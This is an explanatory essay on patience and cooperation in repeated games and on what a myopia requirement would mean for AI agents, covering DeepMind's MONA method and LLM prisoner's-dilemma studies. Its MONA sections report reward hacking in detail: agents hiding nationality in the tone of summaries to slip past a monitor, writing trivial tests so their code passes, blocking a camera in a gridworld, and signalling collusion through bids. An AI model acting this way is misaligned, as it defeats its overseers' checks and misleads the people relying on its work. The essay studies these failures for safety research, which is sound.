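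Only the leader has to be patient. Once the leader has switched to the new format for good, the follower gets 2 by switching and 0 by not switching, so it switches even at δ = 0. If the agents can agree to switch at the same time, neither loses a round, so neither needs patience.

Without such an agreement, patience may not be enough when both agents choose at the same time. Each may keep the old format because it expects the other to do so, and this is an equilibrium at every δ. A switch to the new format is more likely when the agents take turns choosing.

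### Moving one at a time

In *Asynchronous Choice in Repeated Coordination Games*, Lagunoff and Matsui (1996, published in *Econometrica* in 1997) proved that, under certain conditions, patient players always reach the best outcome in pure coordination games, where all players have the same payoffs apart from differences of scale. In the basic version, two players choose simultaneously once and then take turns revising their choices. Each choice is visible to the other player and stays in force until the player who made it moves again.

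One part of the theorem holds at any δ, which is that players never leave the best outcome once they reach it. In the file example, let v be the lowest average payoff per round, weighted by δ, that the agents can get in any equilibrium after both have adopted the new format. The agent whose turn it is can keep the new format, which gives it 2 now and at least v on average from the next round on. So v must be at least (1 − δ) × 2 + δv, which means v is at least 2. Since 2 is also the most they can get, they stay. This works because the agents' payoffs are the same, so neither can punish the other without losing just as much itself.

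The other part of the theorem is about reaching the best outcome, which does require patience. If one agent already uses the new format, the other switches at its next turn, because both then get 2 from then on. An agent whose partner still uses the old format can foresee this, so it switches first if δ is above 0.5, when the later gains are worth giving up one round's payoff. If δ is below 0.5, the two can stay with the old format forever.

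Lagunoff and Matsui extend the result to any finite number of players and to turns that come at random times, as long as no two players can move at once. The requirement of identical payoffs is more restrictive. *A Folk Theorem for Asynchronously Repeated Games* (Yoon 2001) shows that the folk theorem holds if no two players have equivalent payoffs and everyone regularly gets a chance to move. For example, if one agent valued the new format at 1.9 instead of 2, sufficiently patient agents could again be stuck with the old one.

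Matsui and Lagunoff (2001), in *Are "Anti-Folk Theorems" in repeated games nongeneric?*, replied that the answer depends on what one holds fixed. Yoon fixes the payoffs and then makes the players as patient as necessary. If one instead fixes a δ close to 1, every game whose payoffs are close enough to pure coordination still gives nearly the best result in every equilibrium. The two findings are compatible, and Yoon (2003), in *The effective minimax value of asynchronously repeated games*, derives both from a single framework. In one of its examples, two players share a payoff that can be 3, 2, 1 or 0. If they are patient and move at the same time, they may get any average between 2 and 3, whereas if they alternate, they get 3.

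When the parties agree on the best outcome but differ about the rest, moderate patience can work better than high patience. Lagunoff and Matsui describe three ranges of δ for games like this. If δ is low, the players stay in whichever equilibrium they are already in. If δ is close to 1, threats can keep them in bad outcomes. At intermediate values, the best outcome is the only equilibrium in some games. For example, if the second-best payoff is 30% of the way from the worst to the best, their condition guarantees the best outcome for δ between 0.3 and about 0.51.

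The stag hunt is a game of this kind, because a player who hunts hares while the other hunts the stag does better than the one left alone. Ambrus and Ishii (2015), in *On Asynchronicity of Moves and Coordination*, worked out when two hunters who can change their choices only at separate, random moments are sure to end up hunting the stag. They assume that each hunter responds only to what the other is currently doing. Each must then be willing to start hunting the stag alone if the other will join at the next opportunity, and to keep hunting it for now even if the other is about to desert.

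These conditions give very different results for the stag hunts that Dal Bó, Fréchette and Kim gave their students, in which hunting the stag together paid 90 and hunting hares together paid 60. Let w be the weight a hunter puts on payoffs from the time the other next gets a chance to move. In the version that paid 45 for hunting hares while the other hunted the stag and 30 for hunting the stag alone, any w above 0.5 guarantees the stag. In the version that paid 85 and 10 instead, no level of patience guarantees it, because leaving the hares requires a w above 0.63 and staying with the stag when the other is about to switch to hares requires a w below 0.1.

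A deadline can make patience unnecessary. Calcagno, Lovo and colleagues (2013) studied players who can revise their plans at separate moments before a deadline, when the plans take effect. In two-player games where both players rank the same outcome first, that outcome is the only equilibrium. An agent that cared about nothing after the deadline could therefore still help reach that outcome.

### Patient pairs in the stag hunt

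In *Patience, Cognitive Skill, and Coordination in the Repeated Stag Hunt* (2013), Al-Ubaydli, Jones and Weel tested whether people who are more patient in general coordinate better. They analysed data from 167 students, who played ten rounds of the stag hunt with the same partner and could not talk. To measure patience, they asked each student to choose 20 times between $10 the next day and a larger sum, from $10.50 to $20, a week later.

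A student's own patience had no significant effect on how often that student hunted the stag, but the pair's average patience mattered. Both partners hunted the stag in 55% of rounds overall, and this share was about 15 percentage points higher for pairs whose average patience was one standard deviation higher. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95% range of roughly 1 to 29 points. The less patient partner's patience seemed to matter most, since the effect disappeared when the researchers used only the more patient partner's score.

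This result is weaker support than it looks for the idea that patient players make an early sacrifice to reach the better equilibrium. Al-Ubaydli and colleagues found no systematic link between patience and hunting the stag in the first round. Patient players were instead more likely to repeat their previous choice, whether it was the stag or the hare. If they were making a sacrifice for a better future, they should have been quicker to give up the hare.

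The students also faced no delay, because all ten rounds took place in one session and the money from the last round came no later than the money from the first. Someone who prefers $10 tomorrow to $12 next week has no reason to discount the tenth round. The patience test may have measured self-control or steadiness, which would make a player easier to predict. Players hunted the stag again 96% of the time when both partners had just hunted it, but only 51% of the time when they had just hunted it alone.

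Looking ahead could help in one way. After each round, the students saw only their own earnings. Those who had hunted the hare earned the same whatever their partner did, so they learned nothing about the partner. Hunting the stag revealed what the partner had done, at the risk of losing a round's earnings.

The study found no significant effect of intelligence, in line with the stag hunts of Proto and colleagues. Its other results are harder to compare with Dal Bó, Fréchette and Kim's, whose students changed partners every round and so had no lasting partner to lead or wait for. In theory, patience can help a pair reach the stag but isn't needed to stay with it. The students' behaviour is consistent with patience being unnecessary for staying, but it is weak evidence about whether patience helps pairs get there.

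### Work that pays off later

Suppose two agents maintain a program, and their owner scores both on the joint result. Either can use a round to write a test, which lowers both scores by 1 unit now but prevents a loss of 3 units two rounds later. The agents agree completely about what is good, but the test is worth writing to them only if 3δ² ≥ 1, which requires a discount factor δ of at least 0.58.

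In general, giving up c now for a benefit of b after t rounds is worthwhile only if δ ≥ (c/b)^(1/t). The threshold for giving up 1 to get 3 is 0.33 if the wait is one round, 0.80 if it is five and 0.90 if it is ten. A larger benefit lowers the threshold, to 0.71 for a benefit of 30 after ten rounds, but if δ = 0, no later benefit is large enough.

Much useful work takes effort now and brings benefits later. Teaching a newcomer slows an experienced worker down today, and documentation helps whoever has to change the program next year. Tests and shared infrastructure also require effort well before they save any.

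If a round is a single step of work, the temptation test gives each agent a temptation of 1, because not writing the test saves 1 now. This isn't cheating, because the agent that skips the work also loses the later benefit. A party that gave the future full weight and expected nobody to react to its choices would still skip cleaning the kitchen, which is cheating, but it would write the test.

The two problems can also occur together. Suppose the agents have separate goals, and each can spend 1 each round on work that brings the other agent 3. Each stops for good once it sees that the other has stopped. The table compares this with the shared-goal case.

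| What an agent gets for spending 1 | Lowest δ |
|---|---|
| 3 for its partner at once, and the same in return | 0.33 |
| 3 for itself and its partner jointly, two rounds later | 0.58 |
| 3 for its partner two rounds later, and the same in return | 0.69 |

In the last row, an agent that stops helping saves 1 now. Its partner stops in the next round, and the partner's help would have arrived two rounds later. Three rounds from now, the agent therefore loses 3, so the condition for cooperation is 3δ³ ≥ 1. A shared goal lowers the threshold for δ from 0.69 to 0.58, but no further, because the agents still have to wait for help to arrive, as the agents in Willis and colleagues' orchard had to wait.

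Giving the reward earlier removes the need to wait. An overseer who expects a test to save time later could credit the agent for it today, so only the overseer has to look ahead.

### Three uses of patience

Different measures can replace each of three things that patience does, so an estimate of what would be lost by requiring myopia has to consider them separately.

| What patience provides | Example | Lowest δ | Who needs it | What could replace it |
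|---|---|---|---|---|
| A guard against cheating | Cleaning the shared kitchen | 0.5 | Every party with a temptation | A contract, an immediate fine, shared rewards |
| Willingness to wait | Writing a test that pays off two rounds later | 0.58 | Whoever bears the cost now | Immediate credit or payment |
| Help in reaching a better equilibrium | Changing to a better file format | 0.5 | One leader | An agreed date, a rule, an instruction |

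Turn-taking belongs mainly in the last row, although it has no minimum δ. Patient parties are less likely to fight over who goes first, and a coin toss can also settle that.

The losses also occur at different times. Agents that lose what kept them from cheating stop cooperating in arrangements that already work, unless something else restrains them. Agents that are unwilling to wait stop investing, but they can keep using the tests and tools that others have built. Agents that can't lead a change keep their current convention, and if it is already the best one, they lose nothing until a better one becomes available.

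## What a myopia requirement forbids, by horizon and by source of foresight

A rule that AI agents must be myopic could end cooperation in the kitchen or leave it unaffected, depending on how far ahead the agents look, whether their horizon is a fixed time or moves forward with them, and whether someone else looks ahead on their behalf. The table shows four versions of the rule, applied to an agent that acts once an hour and is deciding what to do at 3 p.m.

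| Version of the rule | What the agent counts at 3 p.m. |
|---|---|
| Present action only | The payoff at 3 p.m. |
| Fixed episode, ending at midnight | Every payoff from 3 p.m. to midnight, in full |
| Moving window of two further rounds | The payoffs at 3, 4 and 5 p.m., in full |
| Myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval | The payoff at 3 p.m., plus an immediate reward from an overseer for the later effects that the overseer expects |

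### One action at a time

The first version sets δ to 0 and so removes all three uses of patience. How much cooperation this rules out depends on what counts as one action. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) gives a single turn of dialogue and a single web request as examples of natural units, but an action can be much larger. Suppose Ana's agent chooses only once, between "clean as long as Ben does" and "always skip", and gets the payoffs of many Sundays from that one choice. It can then keep the bargain without looking beyond its present action. A rule that limits the horizon therefore has to limit the size of an action too. *MONA* advises keeping each step safely below the size an agent would need to do something unacceptably dangerous.

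Uncertainty about who will receive which payoff can also make a completely myopic agent cooperate. *Open Problems with Myopia* gives an example in which two players' actions have a 50% chance of being swapped. With the same swap in the kitchen example, an agent that skipped while the other cleaned would get 5 half the time and 0 the other half, averaging 2.5. Each gets 3 if both clean, so neither has a reason to skip. But few real dilemmas work like this.

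### An episode with a fixed end

The second version is closest to what developers already do. In reinforcement learning, an agent practises a task, and training strengthens the behaviour that earned reward. The practice is usually divided into episodes, and nothing that happens after an episode ends affects that episode's reward. An agent that learned to care about exactly what its training rewarded would already obey this version of the rule.

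An agent that cares only about the current episode will still do cooperative work with delayed benefits, unless those benefits would arrive after the episode ends. For example, a test that takes 1 unit of effort to write and saves 3 units two rounds later is worth writing in every round except the last two.

Dilemma bargains do worse, even if the episode is long. Suppose it lasts ten weeks and both flatmates' agents know this. In week 10, nothing that follows counts, so both skip cleaning. In week 9, both know that they will skip in week 10 whatever happens, so they have no reason to clean in week 9 either. The same reasoning, called backward induction, carries back to week 1, and would do so even if the episode lasted a thousand weeks.

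This happens even if Ana and Ben keep sharing the flat for years, because the rule creates a last round in a relationship that had none. If the agents can't tell when the episode will end, the game has a random end again, and cooperation can be stable. So someone who wanted to stop agents from colluding would do better to fix when each episode ends and tell them.

People seldom reason all the way back from the last round. In *Three steps ahead*, Heller (2015) describes a 1986 experiment by Selten and Stoecker in which people played ten-round prisoner's dilemmas. They usually cooperated for the first six rounds and began to defect only during the last four. According to Heller, later work by Johnson and colleagues suggests that the main reason is limited foresight, in that people don't consider the end until it is near. AI agents that reason further ahead might cooperate less than people do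 in the same game.

### A window that moves

Suppose Ben's agent plays grim trigger, and Ana's agent always counts this Sunday and the next two in full, and nothing later. Ana's agent gets 5 + 1 + 1 = 7 if it skips now and 3 + 3 + 3 = 9 if it cleans each time, so it cleans.

The agent could plan to do better still by cleaning twice and then skipping, for 3 + 3 + 5 = 11. But that plan also starts with cleaning. By next Sunday the window has moved forward a week and the best time to skip is again two weeks away, so the agent never defects.

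A window that covers n further rounds is long enough if n × (R − P) ≥ T − R, that is, if the later losses inside the window are at least as large as the temptation. Grim trigger gives the same condition for an agent with δ = n / (n + 1). Seeing two rounds ahead in full is therefore equivalent to a δ of about 0.67, and seeing nine rounds ahead to a δ of 0.9.

| Dilemma | Gain from cheating once | Loss in each later round | Further rounds needed |
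|---|---|---|---|
| The kitchen | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| The hardest game that Dal Bó and Fréchette gave their students (R = 32) | 18 | 7 | 3 |
| Two identical sellers fixing a price | 1/2 of the joint profit | 1/2 | 1 |
| Ten identical sellers fixing a price | 9/10 of the joint profit | 1/10 | 9 |

These numbers apply when the other side reacts in the next round. If Ben's agent took three weeks to notice, Ana's would gain 2 in each of those weeks and would need to see five weeks ahead instead of one.

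A moving window is therefore a weak safeguard against collusion. Two sellers need to look only one round ahead to collude, and a round may be very short. A pricing agent that changes its prices every minute and looks one hour ahead sees 60 rounds, which is equivalent to a discount factor δ of 0.98. A rule that set the horizon in hours or days would hardly restrain such an agent.

*Limited Foresight May Force Cooperation* (Jehiel, 2001) shows that limited foresight can even rule out permanent defection in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, while still allowing permanent cooperation. The players correctly predict the next few rounds, but their view of later payoffs varies with their state of mind. Heller summarises the result as cooperation in all but the first few rounds. The result requires players to have some view of the more distant future, and that view must be able to change. In the simpler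 kitchen example, where later payoffs count for nothing, never cleaning is still stable.

The agents stop cooperating once they can see a known last round. If the flatmates' lease ends after ten weeks and their agents see two weeks ahead, they first see the end in week 8. If they treat the lease as open-ended until then, they clean for seven weeks and skip the last three. Agents that could see all ten weeks from the start would never clean. But if the short-sighted agents could correctly predict in week 7 that both would skip from week 8, they would skip in week 7 too, and the same reasoning would apply to each earlier week, so they would never clean either.

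This gives agents a reason to look further ahead than their partners, since whoever sees the end first can defect first. Heller asks why this doesn't lead to an arms race of foresight. In Heller's model, a population can settle into a mix in which some players notice the end one round ahead and others three rounds ahead. The shorter-sighted players lose a point by cooperating for too long, but opponents who recognise them also cooperate for one more round. The mix is stable only if players can sometimes, but not always, tell how far their opponents look ahead. An enforced limit on foresight could also stop the race, so this version of the rule might even increase cooperation in relationships with a known end.

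### Taking foresight from the overseer

Google DeepMind's MONA, short for "myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval", changes where the foresight comes from. Farquhar and colleagues designed it to prevent reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high reward by doing something its designers would not want. They focus on hacks that take several steps, where an early action sets up a later one.

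An ordinary reinforcement-learning agent chooses its action to maximise the reward for that action plus the expected rewards for all later ones:

r₀ + δr₁ + δ²r₂ + …

A MONA agent maximises only

r₀ + A,

where A is the overseer's approval, an estimate of how much the action improves future prospects. Farquhar, Lindner and Shah, in *MONA*, a blog post about the method, call the first kind of foresight "foresight-via-optimization" and the second "foresight-via-reward". With the first, training can find any sequence of actions that ends in a high reward, whether or not anybody understands it. With the second, it finds actions that make sense to the overseer.

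Farquhar and colleagues prove which things each kind of agent has a reason to influence. An agent has a "control incentive" over something if controlling it could raise the agent's score. When an ordinary agent acts, it has a control incentive over every later state and reward in the episode. A MONA agent has one only over the immediate result of its action, the immediate reward, and the approval for that action. The proof traces the possible chains of cause and effect. An action may change later rewards, but these are not part of the score for choosing it, so the agent gains nothing by changing them.

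An agent trained with MONA still has an incentive to make its present action look good to the overseer, so MONA doesn't prevent single-step hacks, such as telling people what they want to hear.

A second result is that a MONA agent behaves as well as a perfectly patient one if the approval A equals the true long-run value of the situation its action leads to, assuming the best possible choices from then on. If A instead reflects how well an expert would do from that situation, the agent does at least as well as the expert. In principle, then, myopic optimisation need not reduce performance if the overseer's forecasts are good enough.

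### Approval must come before the outcome

The approval must not depend on what the action turns out to cause. An overseer can study a proposed action for months, ask the agent to explain it, or consult other AI systems, but can't wait to see whether the action works before rewarding it. That would reintroduce the later rewards that the myopia requirement excludes.

Farquhar and colleagues showed this with a simulated loan office. An agent first summarised each application, then accepted or rejected it using only the summary. A monitor penalised summaries that mentioned the applicant's nationality. By design, nationality predicted the rewarded decision every time, while the applicant's finances predicted it 70% of the time. An agent trained in the ordinary way learned to hint at nationality through the tone of its summaries, which the monitor didn't catch, and it scored nearly perfectly.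 A MONA agent scored about as well as it could without using nationality.

The researchers then changed the approval by having a fixed copy of the model make a decision from each summary and scoring the summary by the result of that decision. The agent soon learned to slant its summaries to sway the copy, and the hack returned even though the agent's optimisation was still myopic.

### What the coding experiment found

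The method's main coding experiment also had two steps. An agent based on Gemini 1.5 Flash, a small language model, read a programming problem and wrote ten tests for a solution, then wrote the solution. Another copy of the model scored the tests for being valid and correct, but not for covering the whole problem. The solution's score depended mainly on how many of the agent's own tests it passed. The experiment used 649 problems for training and 500 for evaluation, with ten agents trained by each method. Both methods used the same rewards and differed only in that, under MONA, the reward for the solution did not influence how the agent learned to write tests.

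After about 500 training steps, the ordinary agents typically wrote the same trivial test ten times. One agent, asked to sort a list, tested its program only on an already sorted list, and the program returned the list unchanged. MONA agents wrote code that sorted the list. The ordinary agents earned more of the measured reward, but the MONA agents did better on high-quality tests not used in training.

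The setting was somewhat artificial. Gemini was already good at such problems, so the researchers told it to act as a bad programmer to leave room for improvement. They also penalised long programs, which probably favoured the shortcut.

Farquhar and colleagues expect MONA to reduce performance when the reward is reliable. Their example is "Move 37", which DeepMind's AlphaGo played against the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Experts first thought it was a blunder and later recognised it as brilliant. An overseer would probably not have approved it in advance, so a MONA agent would have struggled to learn it. The researchers advised against training the systems of 2025 with MONA, because developers could still detect and correct most reward hacking. They intended it for much more capable systems, whose plans people may be unable to judge.

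Later work suggests that the quality of the overseer may be the main difficulty. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) returned to the simplest of DeepMind's tests, a small grid on which an agent should push one box into a hole. The agent can cheat by blocking a camera with a box and then pushing two boxes in. In DeepMind's released data, ordinary agents cheated 91.5% of the time. MONA agents, whose overseer had perfect foresight, never cheated and did the task as intended 99.9% of the time.

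Heath then replaced the perfect overseer with one that had learned from examples. The best resulting agent never cheated either, but it did the task properly only 11.9% of the time. Heath trained it for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in DeepMind's version, and ran most setups only once. The agent may have had too little practice, and an agent that rarely manages the task also has few chances to cheat at it.

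### Approval in place of patience

None of these experiments tested whether approval can sustain a bargain. DeepMind came closest in a side experiment in which two agents bid against each other in a series of auctions. The researchers expected ordinary agents to collude by taking turns winning for a penny. They expected MONA agents, which learned from one auction at a time, to compete. The ordinary agents tried colluding, in some cases using their opening bids as a code. But they ended up competing as the MONA agents did, so the experiment couldn't show whether MONA prevents collusion.

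However, the objective implies how approval would work in a dilemma. If the overseer's approval adds at least T − R = 2 to the payoff for cleaning, Ana's agent no longer gains by skipping, so it keeps the bargain even at δ = 0.

An overseer who reports an honest forecast may add this much anyway. Suppose the overseer expects cleaning to keep the arrangement going and skipping to end it. Each later Sunday is then worth 3 instead of 1, and the total difference, discounted at the *overseer's* δ, is 2δ / (1 − δ), which is 2 when δ is 0.5 and 18 when it is 0.9. The approval is therefore large enough exactly when the overseer is patient enough to have kept the bargain personally, so the arrangement still needs patience, but now from the overseer.

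The overseer also has to protect the agent from exploitation. If Ana's agent got a bonus of 2 for cleaning regardless of what Ben's agent does, it would clean even for a partner who never did, since 0 + 2 is more than the 1 it gets by skipping. The overseer should therefore give the bonus only while Ben's agent does its part. MONA allows this because the overseer can look at how Ben's agent behaved in the past. But the overseer must not wait to see how Ben's agent responds to Ana's agent's choice this Sunday before rewarding that choice.

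Under this arrangement, the agent's foresight reaches no further than the overseer's, so it will break a bargain whose benefits the overseer fails to see. An overseer can also just as easily approve a harmful bargain. If the overseers of two sellers' agents both want to avoid a price war, each could add enough approval to make its agent hold the high price. Customers would then overpay even though both agents were completely myopic. A rule meant to prevent collusion would therefore have to restrict what overseers may approve as well as how far agents look ahead.

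### Myopic training and myopic agents

Any of these rules could fail if myopic training produces an agent that isn't myopic, which could happen in several ways. A language model learns from text by people who make long plans, and may imitate them. A goal without an end date, such as "collect stamps", may be simpler to learn than "collect stamps until midnight". And if developers keep the versions of an agent that perform best over several months, they select for behaviour that improves performance over months, even if each training episode lasts a day.

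Approval may also teach an agent to pursue a long-term goal, even though its training rewards one action at a time. Suppose an overseer scores each new feature of a program by how many users it is likely to attract. To score well, the agent may learn to forecast user numbers itself and choose whatever raises them most. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that MONA does not guarantee that this won't happen. An agent might even use a single step to commit itself to a plan for later steps.

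### What survives under each version

The table assumes that the agents are as short-sighted as the rule requires and that they have no contracts, fines or shared rewards to hold them to a bargain. The last row applies to harmful bargains such as price-fixing as well as to useful ones.

| Kind of cooperation | Present action only | Fixed episode | Moving window | Myopic with approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
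| **Immediate teamwork**: lifting a crate together | Survives | Survives | Survives | Survives |
| **Delayed teamwork**: writing a test that saves work later | Lost | Survives if the benefit arrives before the episode ends | Survives if the benefit arrives within the window | Survives if the overseer foresees the benefit |
| **Conventions**: keeping to a shared file format | Survive, but nobody leads a costly change to a better one | Survive; an agent may lead a change early in the episode | Survive; an agent may lead a change if others follow soon enough | Survive; the overseer can reward leading a change |
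| **Spot trades**: swapping goods hand to hand | Survive if both sides benefit at once | Survive | Survive | Survive |
| **Dilemma bargains**: taking care of a shared kitchen | Lost | Lost if the agents know which round is last; otherwise can survive | Can survive until a known last round comes into view | Survive if the overseer adds at least T − R for keeping them |

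## Testing whether AI agents cooperate because of the future

How much beneficial cooperation a myopia requirement would prevent depends partly on why AI agents cooperate. An agent that keeps a bargain only to protect later payoffs will break it once it stops caring about them. An agent that would cooperate even in a single meeting may still do so with a shorter horizon. Researchers can tell the two apart by changing only the chance of another round. They have begun to run such tests on language models, and the results differ greatly between models.

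### The continuation-chance test

In the test, an agent plays the same prisoner's dilemma under several stated chances of another round. One chance should be zero, and the others should lie on both sides of the grim-trigger threshold. If the payoffs T, R, P and S are 46, 34, 16 and 12, that threshold is (46 − 34) / (46 − 16) = 0.4, and the stricter risk-dominance threshold is 0.47. Suitable chances would then be 0, 0.2, 0.6 and 0.9.

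| Cooperation at 0 and 0.2 | Cooperation at 0.6 and 0.9 | Likely explanation | Effect of setting the agent's δ to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | High | The agent cooperates because of the future | It stops cooperating |
| High | High | It has another reason, such as concern for its partner | Little change |
| Middling | High | Both | It cooperates less |
| Low | Low | It distrusts its partner or never cooperates | There is little to lose |

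Changing the payoffs gives a second check. If R falls from 34 to 30, the threshold rises to 0.53. An agent that weighs the future correctly should then stop cooperating if its chance of meeting its partner again is still 0.5.

The results can be misleading if a language model repeats the textbook answer to the prisoner's dilemma. It may do so because its training data includes many textbook accounts of the game, often with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. Fresh wording and unfamiliar payoffs make this less likely. The results can also be misleading if the prompt tells the model to maximise its total score, because the test then measures how well the model pursues that goal, not how it would behave without the instruction.

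An agent may also defect only because its partner did. Researchers can avoid this by pairing the agent with a program that plays grim trigger and telling the agent so, as Duffy and colleagues did with people. Finally, a few repetitions are not enough, because an agent that cooperates 20% of the time will defect every time in about one in nine tests with ten repetitions.

### Models that respond to the future and models that don't

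Three experiments come close to this test. In *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models: Evidence from Evolutionary Game Theory*, Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025) ran tournaments in which language models played each other and ten standard strategies, including grim trigger. The payoffs were the same as in the kitchen example, so the threshold for δ was 0.5. Each match had a 10%, 25% or 75% chance of ending after every round, so δ was 0.9, 0.75 or 0.25.

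*Beyond Nash Equilibrium* (Zheng, Zhou and Wang, 2025) tested six models in a version of the experiment Dal Bó ran with people. The payoffs were 100, 65, 35 and 10, which give a threshold of 0.54, and the chance of another round was 0, 0.5 or 0.75.

*Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (Zhu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) used a dilemma in which one agent can give up 1 unit of reward to give another agent 5. The two never meet again, but the recipient posts a public comment about what the donor did. Donors become recipients in the next round, so an agent that helps now can expect a stranger to help it next time. With a discount factor of δ, helping is worthwhile if 5δ ≥ 1, or δ ≥ 0.2. The prompt gave δ as 0.99, 0.5 or 0.1, and described it as the weight the agent should put on later rewards, not as the chance of another round.

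The table compares the highest and lowest δ in each experiment. The highest is always above the threshold and the lowest always below it.

| Experiment | Model | Cooperation at the highest δ | Cooperation at the lowest δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payne and Alloui-Cros (δ = 0.9 and 0.25) | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 85% | 2% |
| | GPT-4o mini | 88% | 96% |
| Zheng and colleagues (δ = 0.75 and 0) | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 99% | 100% |
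| | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 66% | 63% |
| | GPT-4o | 37% | 31% |
| | DeepSeek-V3 | 14% | 3% |
| | o1 | 4% | 3% |
| | DeepSeek-R1 | 1% | 0% |
| Zhu and colleagues (δ = 0.99 and 0.1) | DeepSeek-V3.1, reasoning mode | 100% | 0% |
| | o4-mini | 98% | 1% |
| | Qwen3-235B | 69% | 4% |
| | Kimi K2 | 73% | 52% |
| | DeepSeek-V3.1, chat mode | 94% | 27% |
| | Llama 4 Maverick | 94% | 24% |
| | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 60% | 50% |
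| | GPT-4o mini | 99% | 100% |

Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o mini fit the two types almost perfectly. Gemini's cooperation fell slightly, to 77%, when the chance of the match ending rose from 10% to 25%, and almost vanished at 75%. In its written reasons at 75%, Gemini nearly always mentioned how soon the match might end. GPT-4o mini never defected first in the 75% tournament. In one explanation, it noted the 75% chance of ending, then argued that cooperating "could foster trust". The tournament replaced low-scoring players with copies of high-scoring ones, and GPT-4o mini was eliminated after two of the five phases.

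Older models from the same companies showed a similar contrast. When the chance of the game ending rose from 10% to 25%, cooperation fell from 63% to 47% for Gemini 1.5 Flash but hardly changed for GPT-3.5 Turbo (81% to 80%). However, Payne and Alloui-Cros ran each tournament only once, used the best-known payoffs in the literature, and told the models to maximise their total score.

On average, the models that Zheng and colleagues tested barely responded to the prospect of future interaction. They cooperated 33% of the time at δ = 0 and 38% at both 0.5 and 0.75, while people in the original experiment went from 9% to 38%. The average combines two very different groups. Claude 3.5 Sonnet cooperated almost every time, so it evidently didn't need the prospect of future interaction, while o1 and DeepSeek-R1 almost never cooperated, even at δ = 0.75.

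This doesn't prove that o1 and DeepSeek-R1 ignored the future. At δ = 0.75, a player in this game must believe there is at least a 31% chance that its partner will play grim trigger before cooperating has a higher expected payoff than defecting. Only 38% of all choices were cooperative, and some of those came from Claude 3.5, which seems to have cooperated whatever happened. A model that expected such partners could reasonably have defected.

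Changing the wording had a larger effect than any change in δ. The models cooperated 33% of the time when Zheng and colleagues described a game as having no chance of a second round, and 16% when they described it as lasting one round, although the two descriptions mean the same thing. Claude 3.5 cooperated 100% of the time under the first description and 37.5% under the second. The researchers suspect that mentioning further rounds, even to rule them out, prompts models to cooperate. Each model made at most 32 decisions under each description.

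### Reasoning models and chat models

Zhu and colleagues conclude that reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, follow incentives, whereas chat models often cooperate even when it doesn't benefit them. They removed the benefit in three ways: lowering δ to 0.1, forbidding public comments so that nobody could learn who had helped, and announcing that the game would end after 36 rounds. Without comments, all four models that they class as reasoning models stopped helping entirely. With comments and a known end, these models helped at most 2% of the time. GPT-4o mini, a chat model, helped 36% of the time without comments and 96% with a known end.

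The division between reasoning models and other models isn't clean. Kimi K2, which the researchers count as a reasoning model, still helped about half the times it could at δ = 0.1. DeepSeek-V3.1 in chat mode responded strongly to δ, and it never helped when the researchers forbade comments.

The prompt also limits what we can learn from the experiment about the models' own dispositions. It described each agent as "self-interested, far-sighted" and rational, told it to maximise its discounted reward, and suggested that it consider whether a different choice would earn a higher reward. The reasoning models followed these instructions. At δ = 0.1, DeepSeek-V3.1 explained that the immediate gain from refusing outweighed the harm to its reputation, and at δ = 0.5 it calculated that helping was worth more. The experiment is therefore good evidence about agents whose owners tell them to pursue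 their own payoffs, as the owner of a trading agent might.

### One meeting, or the last of ten

None of the models in these three experiments is newer than 2025. Tests of newer models have mostly used a single round or a known number of rounds. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) gave nine models a one-shot prisoner's dilemma in August 2026. GPT-4o, the oldest, often cooperated. The other eight defected essentially every time: GPT-5.4 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen 3.5 27B. The researchers sampled each decision only ten times, but such close agreement among eight models is unlikely to be chance.

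Two of these models also played ten-round dilemmas in Affonso's April 2026 study. Gemini 3 Flash cooperated 57% of the time and Claude Haiku 4.5 about 39%. The comparison is rough because the prompts and partners differed, but it suggests that most of their cooperation depends on having further rounds.

When players know a game has ten rounds, the last round is like a one-shot test, because nothing in it can affect a later round. In Affonso's ten-round games, Gemini 3 Pro cooperated in 87% of first rounds and more than half of ninth rounds, but never in the tenth. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated in almost all first rounds and still did so in 57% of tenth rounds, compared with 10 to 20% of tenth rounds for people in similar games. GPT-5 Nano cooperated less than 3% of the time in every round.

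Gemini 3 Pro's pattern is close to the best possible against these fixed programs. For example, the highest-scoring reply to a program that copies its partner's last move is to cooperate for nine rounds and defect in the tenth. The 57% for Claude Opus 4.6 may understate its willingness to cooperate when there are no future rounds, because some of the programs always defected. Claude cooperated 93% of the time after a partner had cooperated, but under 5% of the time after a partner had defected.

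Newer models are not consistently more or less cooperative than older ones. In Affonso's games, cooperation fell from 50% for GPT-4o mini to 6% for GPT-5 Mini and 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano, but the larger GPT-5.4 cooperated 48% of the time. Among Google's models, cooperation rose from 8% for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 57% for Gemini 3 Flash. Replacing a model with its successor could therefore raise or lower cooperation substantially, even if the agent's horizon stayed the same.

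### Partners that think alike

Even models that defect in a one-shot dilemma may cooperate with a partner that is likely to choose as they do. This is the superrationality argument from the discussion of myopia, applied to two agents. Suppose Ana's agent believes that Ben's will copy its choice with probability p and will otherwise skip cleaning. Cleaning is worth 3p and skipping is worth 1, so Ana's agent cleans if p is above 1/3, whatever its δ.

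Kundu and colleagues tested this by telling nine models how similar their partner was to them, on a scale from 0% to 100%. Six of the models always defected at 0% and always cooperated at 100%, with full cooperation starting somewhere between 60% and 80%. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every level. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most often at 80% similarity, where it did so 70% of the time, but it never cooperated above that level.

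The models' written reasoning mostly concerned their own payoff and seldom the total for both players, so they don't seem to have cooperated out of kindness. Agents required to be myopic could still cooperate on the basis of similarity, and they could collude on the same basis. But this cooperation was much harder to achieve with more than two players, and some models cooperated even when the similarity score was random noise. An agent that relies on such a score could easily be exploited by a partner that isn't similar to it at all.

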